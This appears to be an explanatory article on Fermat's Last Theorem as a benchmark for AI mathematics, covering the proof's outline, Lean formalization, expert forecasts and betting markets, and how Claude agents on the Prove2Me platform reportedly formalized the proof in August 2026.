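# Fermat's Last Theorem as a Test in Forecasts of AI Mathematics

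## Fermat's Last Theorem and what it means to formalize a proof

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when the exponent n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor. For years afterwards, people forecasting machines' progress in mathematics used a different milestone, a complete proof of the theorem written as code, with a computer checking every step. In August 2026, agents running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the first such proof in eleven days. People had predicted dates for this event and bet money on it, so it can serve as a test of their forecasts. It is harder to judge how much the event reveals about machines' mathematical ability.

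The eleven-day figure comes from Anthropic itself, but the proof is public. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who leads a human project on the same theorem, compiled the code and ran a checking tool on it. He reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that "it checks out".

### The theorem and its proof in outline

Pierre de Fermat wrote his claim in the margin of a book around 1637, adding that he had a marvelous proof which the margin was too narrow to hold. Nobody has ever found a proof using methods he could have known. According to Anthropic's announcement of the computer-checked proof, a German prize of 100,000 marks, offered in 1908, drew 621 wrong attempts within a year. Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent about a year on it, first alone and then with Taylor.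 Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem by R.Taylor and A.Wiles*, dates the end of the work to September 1994 and notes that the two men bypassed the gap rather than closing it. Their two papers appeared in 1995 and total 129 journal pages.

The proof assumes that a counterexample exists and derives a contradiction. It is enough to consider prime exponents, because if n = kp, then aⁿ = (aᵏ)ᵖ, so a counterexample for n is also one for p. Fermat settled exponent 4, which covers the powers of 2, and Euler settled exponent 3. That leaves the primes from 5 upwards. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* outlines the classical route from there, which has five steps.

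1. From the supposed counterexample aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, form the curve Y² = X(X − aᵖ)(X + bᵖ). This is the Frey curve. It is an elliptic curve, meaning roughly a curve with a cubic equation whose points one can add together.
2. Take the points that give zero when one adds them to themselves p times. The symmetries of the algebraic numbers shuffle these points around, and the record of the shuffling is the curve's mod p representation. Work by Barry Mazur in the 1970s shows that this representation is irreducible, which means that it has no smaller representation inside it.
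3. A modular form is a function of a complex variable with an extraordinary amount of symmetry. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem shows that the curve's mod 3 representation, if irreducible, comes from a modular form. Where the prime 3 will not serve, Wiles switches to the prime 5. Either way his own argument now has a place to start.
4. Modularity lifting turns this match at one small prime into a match for the whole curve. The Frey curve is then "modular": a modular form encodes its arithmetic.
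5. Every modular form has a level, a whole number that gives a rough measure of its complexity. Kenneth Ribet's level lowering shows that the mod p representation must also come from a form of level 2, of a type that does not exist at that level. So there was no counterexample.

Ribet's step works only because Mazur's step came first, since level lowering needs an irreducible representation.

### What a proof assistant checks

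The reviewer who caught the gap in 1993 was doing by hand what a proof assistant does mechanically. A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code and the machine checks them. Mahboubi (2016), in *Machine-checked mathematics*, puts the emphasis on what accumulates: the purpose of such tools, in her account, is to build digital libraries of mathematics that a machine can check. The proof assistant in all the work described here is Lean. In Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the code of Buzzard's project, the theorem looks like this:

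```
theorem PNat.pow_add_pow_ne_pow
    (x : ℕ+) (y : ℕ+) (z : ℕ+) (n : ℕ) (hn : n > 2) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

The long name is only a label. The brackets introduce positive whole numbers x, y and z, a whole number n, and an assumption, named hn, that n is greater than 2. The claim comes after the last colon, and in a complete file a proof follows it.

A user can also write the word `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then gives a warning but lets other proofs use the theorem as if it were established. This helps with planning, because users can write the main argument before proving the results it relies on. However, a theorem may look proved while something it depends on, many files away, still uses `sorry`, so a proof is finished only when no `sorry` remains in it or in anything it depends on.

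Lean is large and most of it changes often, but correctness depends on a small program within it called the kernel. Lean translates whatever a person, a search tool or an AI model writes into a formal derivation, and the kernel accepts or rejects that derivation by fixed rules of logic. An error elsewhere in Lean can waste a user's time, but it should not cause the kernel to accept a false theorem. A machine-written proof of 13 million lines can therefore deserve trust even though nobody has read it through.

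The kernel accepts some statements without proof, called axioms, and Lean has three standard ones. The axiom propext makes two statements equal if each implies the other, Quot.sound makes related objects equal once they have been sorted into classes, and Classical.choice picks an element from any collection that is not empty. Mathlib, the community's main library of mathematics in Lean, relies on the same three. But users can add any other statement as an axiom, including Fermat's Last Theorem itself, so people check whether a theorem is really proved by having Lean print the axioms behind it. For the August 2026 formalization, Anthropic reports only the standard three and no sorry.

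A spoof shows what can go wrong when no one checks which axioms a Lean proof uses. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security firm found in a Lean function for extracting part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives the empty text, while its compiled version gives the entire text. Together, the two results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction every statement follows, including Fermat's. The firm said that the kernel was not at fault. The spoof depends on running compiled code and trusting the result, and Lean lists that trust as an additional axiom, so anyone who checks the list can see it.

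### Why one line needs thousands of pages

The theorem is easy to state in Lean. Mathlib has it as a definition, FermatLastTheorem, which names the statement without proving it. A reader who knows what powers and whole numbers are can check that the Lean line above matches Fermat's claim.

The proof is harder to formalize than the statement, because after the first few lines it moves beyond whole numbers. The first definition in *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the written plan of the Imperial project, is a "Frey package", which is a counterexample put into a convenient form: three nonzero integers a, b and c without common factors and a prime p of at least 5, such that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, a leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, and b is even. This definition takes one sentence on paper, but in Lean it is a record with thirteen entries, four for the numbers and nine for the conditions on them.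 It is about as simple as the definitions get. Later ones cover elliptic curves, the symmetries of the algebraic numbers, representations and modular forms, and each depends on other definitions that somebody must already have written. Until a definition exists in code, nobody can state the theorems that use it.

Some of these definitions take a lot of work to formalize. In an April talk, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) compared two that Mathlib already had. The definition of the natural numbers takes a couple of lines, while the definition of Riemannian manifolds, the curved spaces of geometry, took many months of thought, experiment and review. He then listed objects from the full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Mathlib still lacked, including Shimura varieties and the automorphic forms that generalize modular forms.

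Buzzard put the papers of Wiles and of Taylor and Wiles at around 150 pages, and the full proof at 2,000 to 3,000. The extra pages are proofs of the results those papers rely on. A journal article can cite a theorem from 1977 without proving it, but a proof assistant also needs the theorem's proof, and the proofs of whatever that one cites, down to the axioms or to something already in the library.

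The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* compares formalizing the proof to explaining it to Diophantus, the ancient Greek mathematician whose book Fermat was annotating. Diophantus would understand the statement, but somebody would have to invent zero and the negative numbers before the proof could begin. The Mathlib library provides a much higher starting point, since it covers most of an undergraduate degree and parts of some master's courses. By April 2026, after eight and a half years of work, it had reached 2.25 million lines but still fell well short of what Wiles took as known.

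### Formalizing a proof and finding one

Formalizing a piece of mathematics means writing it in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. The mathematics is normally already known, but the formalizer has to supply everything that human authors skip because their readers will find it obvious. The formalizer also chooses how to set up each definition, and a poor choice can make every later proof harder.

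Autoformalization is formalization in which a machine writes the code. Buzzard describes it as translating natural language into Lean. When he was applying for his grant in 2023, it seemed out of reach to him because the internet had billions of lines of Python for a model to learn from but only millions of lines of Lean, and there was no large collection of mathematical sentences in ordinary language paired with Lean versions. Neither shortage had changed much by March 2026, when the company Math Inc autoformalized a prize-winning result on packing spheres in 24 dimensions. The formalization was 200,000 lines long and apparently took a week.

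Finding a new proof is different from formalizing a known one. Somebody working on an open problem does not know which ideas will work, and often does not know whether the statement is true, while somebody formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem knows both and can look up the details in books. Buzzard wrote on Xena that, mathematically, the August 2026 formalization "tells us essentially nothing", because he had already been 99.9% sure that the proof was right and, as far as he could tell, the new code faithfully follows the early literature. Anthropic makes the same distinction, contrasting the formalization with recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which did produce new mathematics.

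Formalizing a proof can sometimes require finding part of it. Someone who tried to formalize Wiles's argument in the summer of 1993 would have got stuck at the gap, and could not have continued without the idea that Wiles and Taylor needed another year to find. The same thing often happens on a much smaller scale, when a textbook calls a step clear and the formalizer has to work out why. Formalizing a sound and well-documented proof requires many of these small inventions, but not a large one like Wiles and Taylor's.

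### From a Dutch challenge to the Imperial project

The idea of checking Wiles's proof by computer is almost as old as the proof. In November 1994, within weeks of the proof's repair, *Wiles' proof of the Fermat Theorem* (Meglicki, 1994), a message to the QED mailing list, said this would be "an ideal Holy Grail" for the project. QED was an early plan for a computer-checked library of mathematics. On 5 July 2005 the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed ten hard research problems for his field, and the first was to formalize Wiles's proof and verify it by computer. The web page *Computer verification of Wiles' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* records the wording and its author's guess that the job would take around fifty years.

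The theorem became a fixture, though, because of a web page called *Formalizing 100 Theorems*. Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist at Nijmegen, keeps the page to track how many of a "top 100" of mathematical theorems each proof assistant has covered. He did not choose the theorems and calls the selection rather arbitrary, but people use his page to judge proof systems, "rightly or wrongly", as Wheeler remarks on the site of Metamath, one of those systems. Most of the entries are undergraduate or master's material, such as the irrationality of the square root of 2. Fermat's Last Theorem is so far out of line with the rest that Buzzard (2022), in *Formalising Fermat*, suspected that its inclusion was either a joke or due to ignorance of the proof. He guessed that it needed perhaps a hundred times as much mathematics as the other 99 together. Two entries had yet to be formalized at that point,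 and by April 2026 Fermat's Last Theorem was the only one left.

Serious attempts began with modest aims. *Towards formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Chow, 2022) quotes a January 2022 message in which Wiedijk called the theorem one of the grand challenges of the field. He proposed starting with the definitions and main statements and leaving the proofs for later. Buzzard, a former doctoral student of Taylor's, had talked since 2017 about formalizing the whole argument in Lean. He wrote a grant proposal in 2023, and the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave him £1 million over five years. According to Imperial College London, the funding ends in September 2029.

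In the proposal, Buzzard offered to "reduce" Fermat's Last Theorem to the 1980s, that is, to prove in Lean that it follows from results in print by 31 December 1989. He did not promise a full proof, which would have required formalizing thousands of pages when earlier projects had covered a few hundred at most. The project may assume the older results without proof, including Mazur's theorem from step 2 above and much of Robert Langlands's work. The goal is roughly to formalize the papers of Wiles and of Taylor and Wiles while assuming the results they cite, although the project follows a more recent variant of the argument, which Taylor planned. Buzzard also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to produce a document in which people can explore the modern proof.

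Because the plan allows for assumptions, the number of sorrys left in the code is a poor guide to how far the project was from a full proof. *Verification Overview*, an automated survey, counted 1,659 proved theorems and only 29 with a sorry. But one sorry can stand for a lemma a student could finish in a day, or for Mazur's theorem, whose proof is a paper of about 150 pages. The blueprint leaves Mazur's theorem until after the first phase, which ends in 2029.

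## The predictions and bets made before August 2026

Funding for the Imperial project ends in September 2029, and people used that date as a reference point when guessing how soon a computer would check a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians who work with proof assistants gave opinions, mostly without probabilities. Users of the website Manifold bet play money on the theorem. Forecasters on Metaculus gave probabilities, without staking anything, on the broader question of whether AI could formalize any published proof. People also bet real money on that broader question, but apparently not on the theorem itself.

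### Why forecasters chose this theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is famous, and it was the only theorem on Wiedijk's list of 100 still to be formalized. Karatarakis (2024), one of Wiedijk's doctoral students, noted in May that the other 99 had been formalized. From then on, predicting when the list would be complete meant predicting when this theorem would be formalized. Lean's website called it "a significant benchmark for formal verification technology" for the same reason.

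The fame of Fermat's Last Theorem also made it likely that somebody would try to formalize it. A theorem can stay unformalized for decades because nobody wants to spend the time, so forecasts about such theorems are mostly forecasts of people's interest. In his April 2026 talk, Buzzard said that companies working on autoformalization choose projects that look impressive because they need to show that their software works.

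Because the statement is so simple, there is also little room to argue over whether a machine has proved it. With a Lean proof, the kernel does nearly all the checking, while many other tests of advanced AI need a judge. One bet from December 2024 includes the task of writing "Pulitzer-caliber" books, and a panel will have to decide whether any AI-written book is good enough.

Even when Lean accepts a proof, somebody still has to check what the symbols in the theorem mean. Two joke proofs in *Will FLT be formalized soon?* (Ericson, 2023), a June 2023 discussion on the Lean community's chat server, show why. Jireh Loreaux said that people would accept a verified proof quickly because the statement involves such simple objects, but that they would have to trust the definitions behind it. He then posted a fake proof in which he had redefined powers, a few lines above the theorem, so that every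 power equals 1. The line xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ still looked like Fermat's claim, but it now meant 1 + 1 ≠ 1, which Lean proves at once. Kyle Miller answered with a fake that made Lean replace the statement of any theorem named FLT with "True". When he asked Lean which axioms his proof used, it listed none, so a clean list of axioms does not guarantee that somebody has proved the right theorem. Such tricks are fairly easy to rule out when the statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. For a theorem about Shimura varieties, somebody would have to check a long chain of definitions first.

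The Imperial project gave forecasters a human baseline, since it had a funded team, a public plan and an end date. That date was for reducing the theorem to results known in the 1980s, not for the full proof. On Manifold's *Will we have a formalized proof of the Modularity theorem by 2029-05-01?*, a trader betting on yes wrote that Buzzard had received a million pounds to formalize Wiles's proof fully by October 2029, and worried that he would have to finish five months early. A trader betting on no corrected this by quoting the proposal. A full proof by 2029 would have been far ahead of Buzzard's plan.

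### What the experts expected

The oldest estimate is the guess of fifty years on the web page about Bergstra's 2005 challenge, which pointed to the 2050s.

Some researchers expected far stronger machine mathematicians without tying their forecasts to Fermat's Last Theorem. Fortune (2026) reported, in a July article about an AI result on the Jacobian conjecture, that Christian Szegedy of Google had warned of a "supermathematician" about five years earlier. As reported, the warning has no deadline and does not mention Fermat, so the August 2026 formalization cannot settle whether he was right.

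In a talk in September 2022, before he had a grant, Buzzard said that a fully formalized proof was "a long way" off, although he could see a route to one in Lean. He expected that within five years, so by 2027, the theorem would probably be reduced to several difficult statements about 20th-century mathematics. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which had ended in July 2022, gave him some confidence that it should be possible to formalize Wiles's proof, "or at least to start". Johan Commelin, Adam Topaz and others had formalized a theorem that Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze proved in 2019, using 85,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib, which then had about a million. Most earlier projects of that size had dealt with long proofs about simple objects, whereas this one dealt with complicated objects, as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would.

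In the chat discussion of June 2023, some experienced Lean users said how long they thought the work would take. The discussion began after Lars Ericson suggested to the mathematician Terence Tao that formalizing the theorem would take him only two weeks. Loreaux called it "ludicrous" to think that one person, or even a team, could do it in that time, with the qualification "at this point in time".

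Commelin replied with a thought experiment in which someone only has to write out a detailed proof in ordinary mathematical English. They may take for granted everything that anyone has formalized in any proof assistant, they can consult any library in the world, and experts answer their emails within a minute. Commelin claimed that nobody could finish even this in two weeks, because there would be several thousand pages to type. He doubted that anyone could write 100 pages a day for 14 days, and even that would produce only 1,400 pages.

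Joseph Myers argued from the amount of labour needed. People often claim that some programmers are ten times as productive as others. If the same holds for formalizers, he wrote, the fastest ones might cut the work from 500 person-years to 50, or from 100 to 10, but two weeks would still be orders of magnitude too little. Ericson gave the prevailing estimate as "around 2030 for a team", and by 8 July he had conceded that perhaps no number of weeks would be enough. Myers seems to have meant his figures as illustrations, but they give an idea of what the 2030 estimate required. A team would need about 14 people working full time to do 100 person-years of work in seven years, and about 71 to do 500.

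Commelin and Myers both assumed that people would write the code. Commelin's argument depends on how fast one person can write, and Myers's on how much faster the best formalizers are than the rest. Neither argument limits how fast thousands of copies of a program could work at the same time. The assumption was natural in 2023, when autoformalization at this level seemed out of reach to Buzzard too.

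When Buzzard announced his grant on Twitter that August, he wrote that it would free him from teaching and administration for five years. In a passage that a Manifold trader quoted, he suspected that this "will not be enough to get it done", but thought it would be enough "to make a big dent in it". Buzzard said in 2026 that a complete formalization had not seemed impossible to him in 2023, but that it would clearly take a very long time.

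By the spring of 2026, companies were making large claims for their software. On 31 March, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford gave a talk, *Scaling up autoformalization*, about Math Inc.'s formalization agent, Gauss. According to the abstract (Lichtman, 2026), Gauss had increased its output of code a thousandfold within a year. It had helped a human-led team formalize the proof on sphere packing in dimension 8, and the following week it had formalized dimension 24 "end-to-end". Lichtman calls the result the largest single Lean proof in history. The abstract presents the developers' view, and the increase in code does not imply an equal increase in the difficulty of what the code proves.

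Buzzard spoke in Exeter eight days later and set out the optimists' case before explaining why he doubted it. In March a group in Beijing called Archon had formalized two research-level lemmas in four days for $2,000. Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta had used 13,000 agents running on Claude Opus to formalize a 700-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics in a week for $100,000. At that rate, the 2,000 to 3,000 pages of a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take three to four weeks and cost roughly $290,000 to $430,000. He joked that perhaps he should spend the grant on a cruise around the world, come back in 2028, formalize the whole theorem in a week with whatever tools existed by then, and claim victory.

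A Math Inc employee had tweeted about the matter. Buzzard's reply on his next slide was that he "never stopped laughing", though he reserved the right to stop later. His main reason was that the proof needs complicated definitions which Mathlib lacked and which, he said, AI could not yet write. He ended the talk with three expectations:

- He was still confident that his project would have reduced the theorem to statements from the 1980s by 2029.
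- He could not currently "really see a path" to formalizing all of it by 2029.
- AI optimists would say that all of it would be done within a year, so by April 2027.

It would be unfair to read the second of these as a prediction that no full proof would appear by 2029, because Buzzard gave no probability and said that things would change, though he did not know when. He also set the optimists two challenges, to formalize Mazur's theorem and to define a family of spaces that every known proof needs, so he had thought about what evidence would change his mind. His own plans assumed that plenty of work would remain for people. By the end of 2026 he hoped to have a clear written plan for the reduction. He expected a fair amount to be left to formalize, most of it suitable only for number theorists at doctoral level or above, though he asked whether a machine might do it instead.

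The one-year forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because Buzzard attributed it to "AI optimists" without naming any. He mentioned that Math Inc planned to formalize the whole theorem, but gave no deadline. Still, the one-year forecast is the only expert forecast here with a deadline close enough to make the August 2026 formalization unsurprising. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* later said the work "was expected to take years". That fairly describes Buzzard's view and the 2023 discussion, but omits the optimists' forecast.

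### Play-money prices on the theorem

On Manifold, users write questions and bet on the answers with a play currency called mana (Ṁ). A question's price reflects the traders' collective estimate of the probability that the answer will be yes. Three questions relate to Fermat's Last Theorem.

The market with the most trading was about a related result, the modularity theorem, which states that every elliptic curve over the rational numbers is modular. Wiles needed this only for a class called semistable curves, and other mathematicians proved the general case later. As one trader pointed out, a project aimed at Fermat's Last Theorem has little reason to prioritize the general case. In July 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 65% chance that somebody would have published a full formal proof of the general theorem by 1 May 2029. By October, they gave it a 74% chance.

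Fermat's Last Theorem was one option in Manifold's *Which theorems will be formally proven in Lean by the end of 2028?*, where its price was 78% in October 2025. Six months later the price had dropped to 63%, and the question's title said "officially formally proven" instead of "formally proven".

The Manifold market *Will Fermat's last theorem proof be completely formalized in Lean in 2026?* had the nearest deadline. Although its title mentions only Lean, it resolves to yes only if a complete proof goes into Mathlib by the end of 2026. Traders put the chance at 11% in March 2026 and 9% in May.

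| Date of price | Event | Price | Traders | Mana traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Modularity theorem formalized by 1 May 2029 | 65% | 28 | 7,834 |
| October 2025 | Modularity theorem formalized by 1 May 2029 | 74% | 28 | 8,339 |
| October 2025 | Fermat's Last Theorem proven in Lean by end of 2028 | 78% | 15 | 496, across all theorems listed |
| March 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib by end of 2026 | 11% | 13 | 273 |
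| April 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem proven in Lean by end of 2028 | 63% | 22 | 988, across all theorems listed |
| May 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib by end of 2026 | 9% | 15 | 331 |

These markets are so small that one new user with a strong opinion could have moved any of the prices a long way. Manifold offers new users Ṁ1,000 to start trading, which is more than the total traded in either question about Fermat's Last Theorem. In the 2028 question, traders had spread their Ṁ988 over 18 theorems.

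The fall from 78% to 63% is therefore hard to interpret. It happened during the half-year in which Gauss formalized the sphere-packing proofs, which one would expect to raise the price. On the same list, the four colour theorem rose from 44% to 71%, and the 15 and 290 theorems, two results about which whole numbers certain quadratic expressions can produce, rose from 50% to 66%. Perhaps some traders had learned more about how long Wiles's proof is, but a bet or two by one person would explain the fall equally well.

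The four colour theorem also shows that such prices depend on more than difficulty. Buzzard lists it among the famous proofs that people formalized by hand earlier this century, so a Lean version would have a finished formalization to follow. Yet in April its price was only eight points above that of Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had formalized in any system. Perhaps traders were less sure that anybody would bother to write the Lean version.

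A rough calculation allows a comparison of the 2028 and 2026 questions. If the chance of a finished proof was the same in every month, a 63% chance by the end of 2028, as seen from April 2026, corresponds to about 23% by the end of 2026. Traders who expected the tools to keep improving would have put the chance for 2026 below 23%. The Mathlib question stood at about 10%, and a lower figure makes sense because that question also required the proof to be merged.

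Even 10% was probably too high for that question. By late January 2026 a trader had asked whether everyone might agree that a proof was correct while it stayed outside Mathlib. Buzzard replied in the comments that this was "almost certainly what will happen, at least initially", because large projects often add many of their basic facts to Mathlib but not the main theorem. He also said that, as far as he knew, his own repository was the only one actively working on the theorem. The question's creator agreed that the rule did not match what the question was meant to measure, but left it alone to avoid harming people who had already bet. A trader who believed Buzzard should have bet on no even if certain that a complete proof would appear in 2026, so the price is nearly useless as evidence of when people expected one.

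None of the three questions required a machine to write the proof, but traders were probably counting on help from AI when they put the chance of a full proof by the end of 2028 at 78%. The only project that Buzzard knew to be working on the theorem had promised much less than a full proof, and its funding ran until nine months after that deadline. Some traders may instead have misread the terms of the project's grant.

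### Real money on arbitrary proofs

Public bets for real money concerned a more general ability. In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people in every area, by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about current AI, offered to bet against it. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI*, Marcus wrote that he had received no reply to the offer and argued that Musk had a poor record with timelines. Marcus proposed five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029. The last was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, written in ordinary language, into a form that a computer can verify.

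Under the terms quoted in The Next Web (2022), Musk, or anybody else who took the bet, would win if AI managed at least three of the five tasks in 2029. According to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and other experts joined in until the pool reached $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet. Musk had still not replied when Marcus and Wadhwa wrote.

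Marcus found an opponent two and a half years later. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, announced a bet on ten tasks. The tenth is converting arbitrary proofs. If AI systems can perform at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They say four of the tasks are for ordinary adults, two are for experts and four are at the limits of the most capable people. Judging by the list's order, converting proofs belongs to the hardest group, along with writing Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries.

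Brundage puts up ten times as much as Marcus, so at these odds he breaks even if the probability of success is 10/11, or about 91%. The terms soften this somewhat, because both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, and the loser gives up only the choice of charity. They also say the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

Neither wager sets separate odds for formalizing proofs. Brundage can win even if AI fails at two of the ten tasks, and the proof task could be one of them. Under the terms offered to Musk, AI could fail at two of five tasks and a bet on it would still win. Even a confident bettor might therefore have expected AI to fail at the proof task.

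A footnote to the 2024 bet also makes the task easier. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording, he and Ernest Davis, who had first framed the challenge, settled on a test with 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The AI must succeed on all 20, but the test covers only proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or that need only a limited number of extra pages to connect to those libraries. Marcus and Brundage left that number to be announced. Unless it was in the thousands, the papers of Wiles and of Taylor and Wiles would not have qualified in December 2024, because Mathlib lacked so much of what they cite. A program could therefore pass this test and still be unable to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem.

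A few searches found no real-money bet on the theorem itself, but they did not cover every listing on the real-money sites Kalshi, Polymarket and Long Bets, so a small bet may exist there. The prices in mana are therefore the closest thing to betting odds on the August 2026 event.

### Probabilities for the same ability

Marcus's fifth task from 2022 also became a question on Manifold and Metaculus, and it drew far more people than questions about the theorem did. In Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof...*, 98 traders had bet about Ṁ14,000 and the price was 83%. The price probably dates from 2025, judging by the deadlines of the questions listed beside it. The creator will accept success on at least 75% of the proofs that mathematicians post to the preprint server arXiv in 2029.

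By November 2025 at the latest, some months before the public demonstrations of March 2026, 127 people had answered Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature...*, which has a deadline of the end of 2029. Their median forecast was 85% and their mean was 74.8%, which suggests that most forecasters were confident while a minority gave much lower probabilities.

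Both figures are higher than the 63% to 78% that traders gave Fermat's Last Theorem, even though software that can formalize any proof can formalize this one. Part of the difference is the deadline, which is a year later for the wider questions. The 75% rule on Manifold probably matters more. The full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is far longer than an ordinary research paper, and software could meet the 75% threshold while failing on the longest proofs and on those that need the most new definitions.

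The theorem was easier in another respect, because a company could choose it in advance, study the literature and spend heavily on one attempt. The wider questions require software that works on proofs nobody selected for it. For this reason, the bet between Marcus and Brundage limits spending, with a suggested limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. A forecaster who used Fermat's Last Theorem as a stand-in for arbitrary proofs assumed that its extra length would roughly offset the advantage of choosing the target.

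## How Claude formalized the theorem in August 2026

Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic whose group at Columbia University builds tools for AI formalization, chose Fermat's Last Theorem to find out whether Claude could make progress on it. According to Anthropic, Claude got further than he expected. Almost everything known about how the agents wrote the proof comes from a post and a timeline that the company published. The timeline includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Claude chose most of these excerpts, usually from around important moments, so they are poor evidence of how often things went wrong.

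### The first attempts

Several early attempts failed. The agents had some success at first, but they soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together. According to DAPLab, the Columbia lab where Peng and others built the platform the agents later used, the agents also duplicated work because they had no shared record of which results depended on which.

Anthropic says the failed attempts supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, not counting boilerplate, the standard text that software generates for every file. Without boilerplate, the proof has roughly 735,000 lines, about a third of the size of Mathlib. The eleven days leave out the time that agents spent on the code reused from the failed attempts. Anthropic does not say how long those attempts took or what they cost.

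The effort succeeded after Peng's team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform for formalizing mathematics, and ran the agents with new software built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concluded that the model had stayed the same and that the platform alone explained the success. However, Anthropic does not say which model the failed attempts used, and the later run could also draw on code from those attempts. The platform developers' own paper, *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is more careful about their smaller projects. It points out that better models and a better platform arrived together, and that separating their effects would require running the same model with and without the platform. Prove2Me addresses the problems that Anthropic describes, so it probably helped a great deal, but nobody has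 published that comparison for Fermat's Last Theorem.

### How Prove2Me divides up a proof

A large Lean project is normally a collection of files that import one another, with `sorry` marking the gaps. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why having many agents fill gaps in the same files works poorly. When someone changes a file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if the change affects only a proof and not the statement. Agents who edit the same files also make conflicting changes that somebody has to merge, and in earlier large projects the merge queue delayed everyone.

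The basic unit on Prove2Me is a card, which holds one theorem statement that nobody can edit once an agent has posted it. The proof goes in a separate file and may use the statements on other cards, including cards that nobody has proved yet. The developers call a proof of this kind a proof-sketch. It is a complete Lean proof that the card's statement is true if the statements it uses from other cards are true.

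An agent can write a sketch that reduces a hard theorem to, say, four easier statements, and post those as new cards. Other agents can work on any of the four without compiling the theorem above it. If one of the four is still too hard, somebody can reduce it in the same way. When an agent proves the last of them, the platform marks the original theorem as proved, along with any theorem whose only unproved dependency was the original.

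The cards form a graph, with an arrow from each theorem to the statements that its proof uses. This graph must not contain a cycle, because if the proof of A used B and the proof of B used A, Lean could accept both sketches although nobody had proved either statement. The graph also gave the agents a shared memory. An agent that had lost track of what it was doing could look up which statements were still open and choose one, and dozens of agents could do this at the same time.

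Each card also has a plain-language description that agents can search. Chen and colleagues instruct agents to look for an existing statement before posting a new one, and Anthropic credits the search with making the proof simpler. But the search covers only cards. While proving a card, an agent could write any number of small lemmas in its own file, where other agents would not find them.

### One statement from posting to acceptance

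Chen and colleagues follow one lemma through the system. It comes from a smaller project on the platform, a formalization of Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture. Huang's proof is about networks made from the corners and edges of high-dimensional cubes.

The lemma concerns a network of m points, some of them joined in pairs, and a symmetric m × m table of numbers, A. The entry for two points is 0 if they are not joined, and −1, 0 or 1 if they are. The largest eigenvalue of A, written λ₁, is the largest number λ for which some list of numbers x, not all zero, satisfies Ax = λx. The lemma states that some point in the network has at least λ₁ neighbours.

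An agent posts this as a card named max_degree_ge_lambda_max. The card contains a description in words, a list of the Mathlib files the statement needs, and the statement in Lean, which ends in `sorry` because there is no proof yet. The agent has to decide how to express "network" in Lean. Here the statement accepts any rule for which points are joined, instead of Mathlib's definition of a graph, so that the main proof can apply the lemma directly to parts of a cube. The platform compiles the card to check that the statement is valid Lean, and the lemma is then open for any agent to prove.

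The proof is short on paper. Let v be a point where |xᵥ| is largest. Row v of Ax = λ₁x expresses λ₁xᵥ as a sum with at most one nonzero term for each neighbour of v, and each term is at most |xᵥ| in absolute value. So λ₁|xᵥ| is at most |xᵥ| times the number of neighbours, and dividing by |xᵥ| gives the lemma.

To submit a proof, an agent writes it in a Lean file under the name "solution", with exactly the same statement as the card and without `sorry` or any new axiom. The agent must also explain the idea in words. The platform compiles the file with the versions of Lean and Mathlib that the card specifies and checks that the two statements match. If they do, it accepts the proof. An agent can also settle a card by proving that its statement is false.

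The sketch for Huang's main theorem uses this lemma and three others. When agents have proved all four, the platform marks the main theorem as proved without anyone having to reopen its file.

### Checking statements before proving them

Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement, so a false lemma could not have made the final theorem wrong, but it could have wasted a lot of work. Agents might have spent days trying to prove it, and every sketch that used it would have been useless. Because nobody can edit a card, the agents would have had to post a corrected statement and repair everything that relied on the old one.

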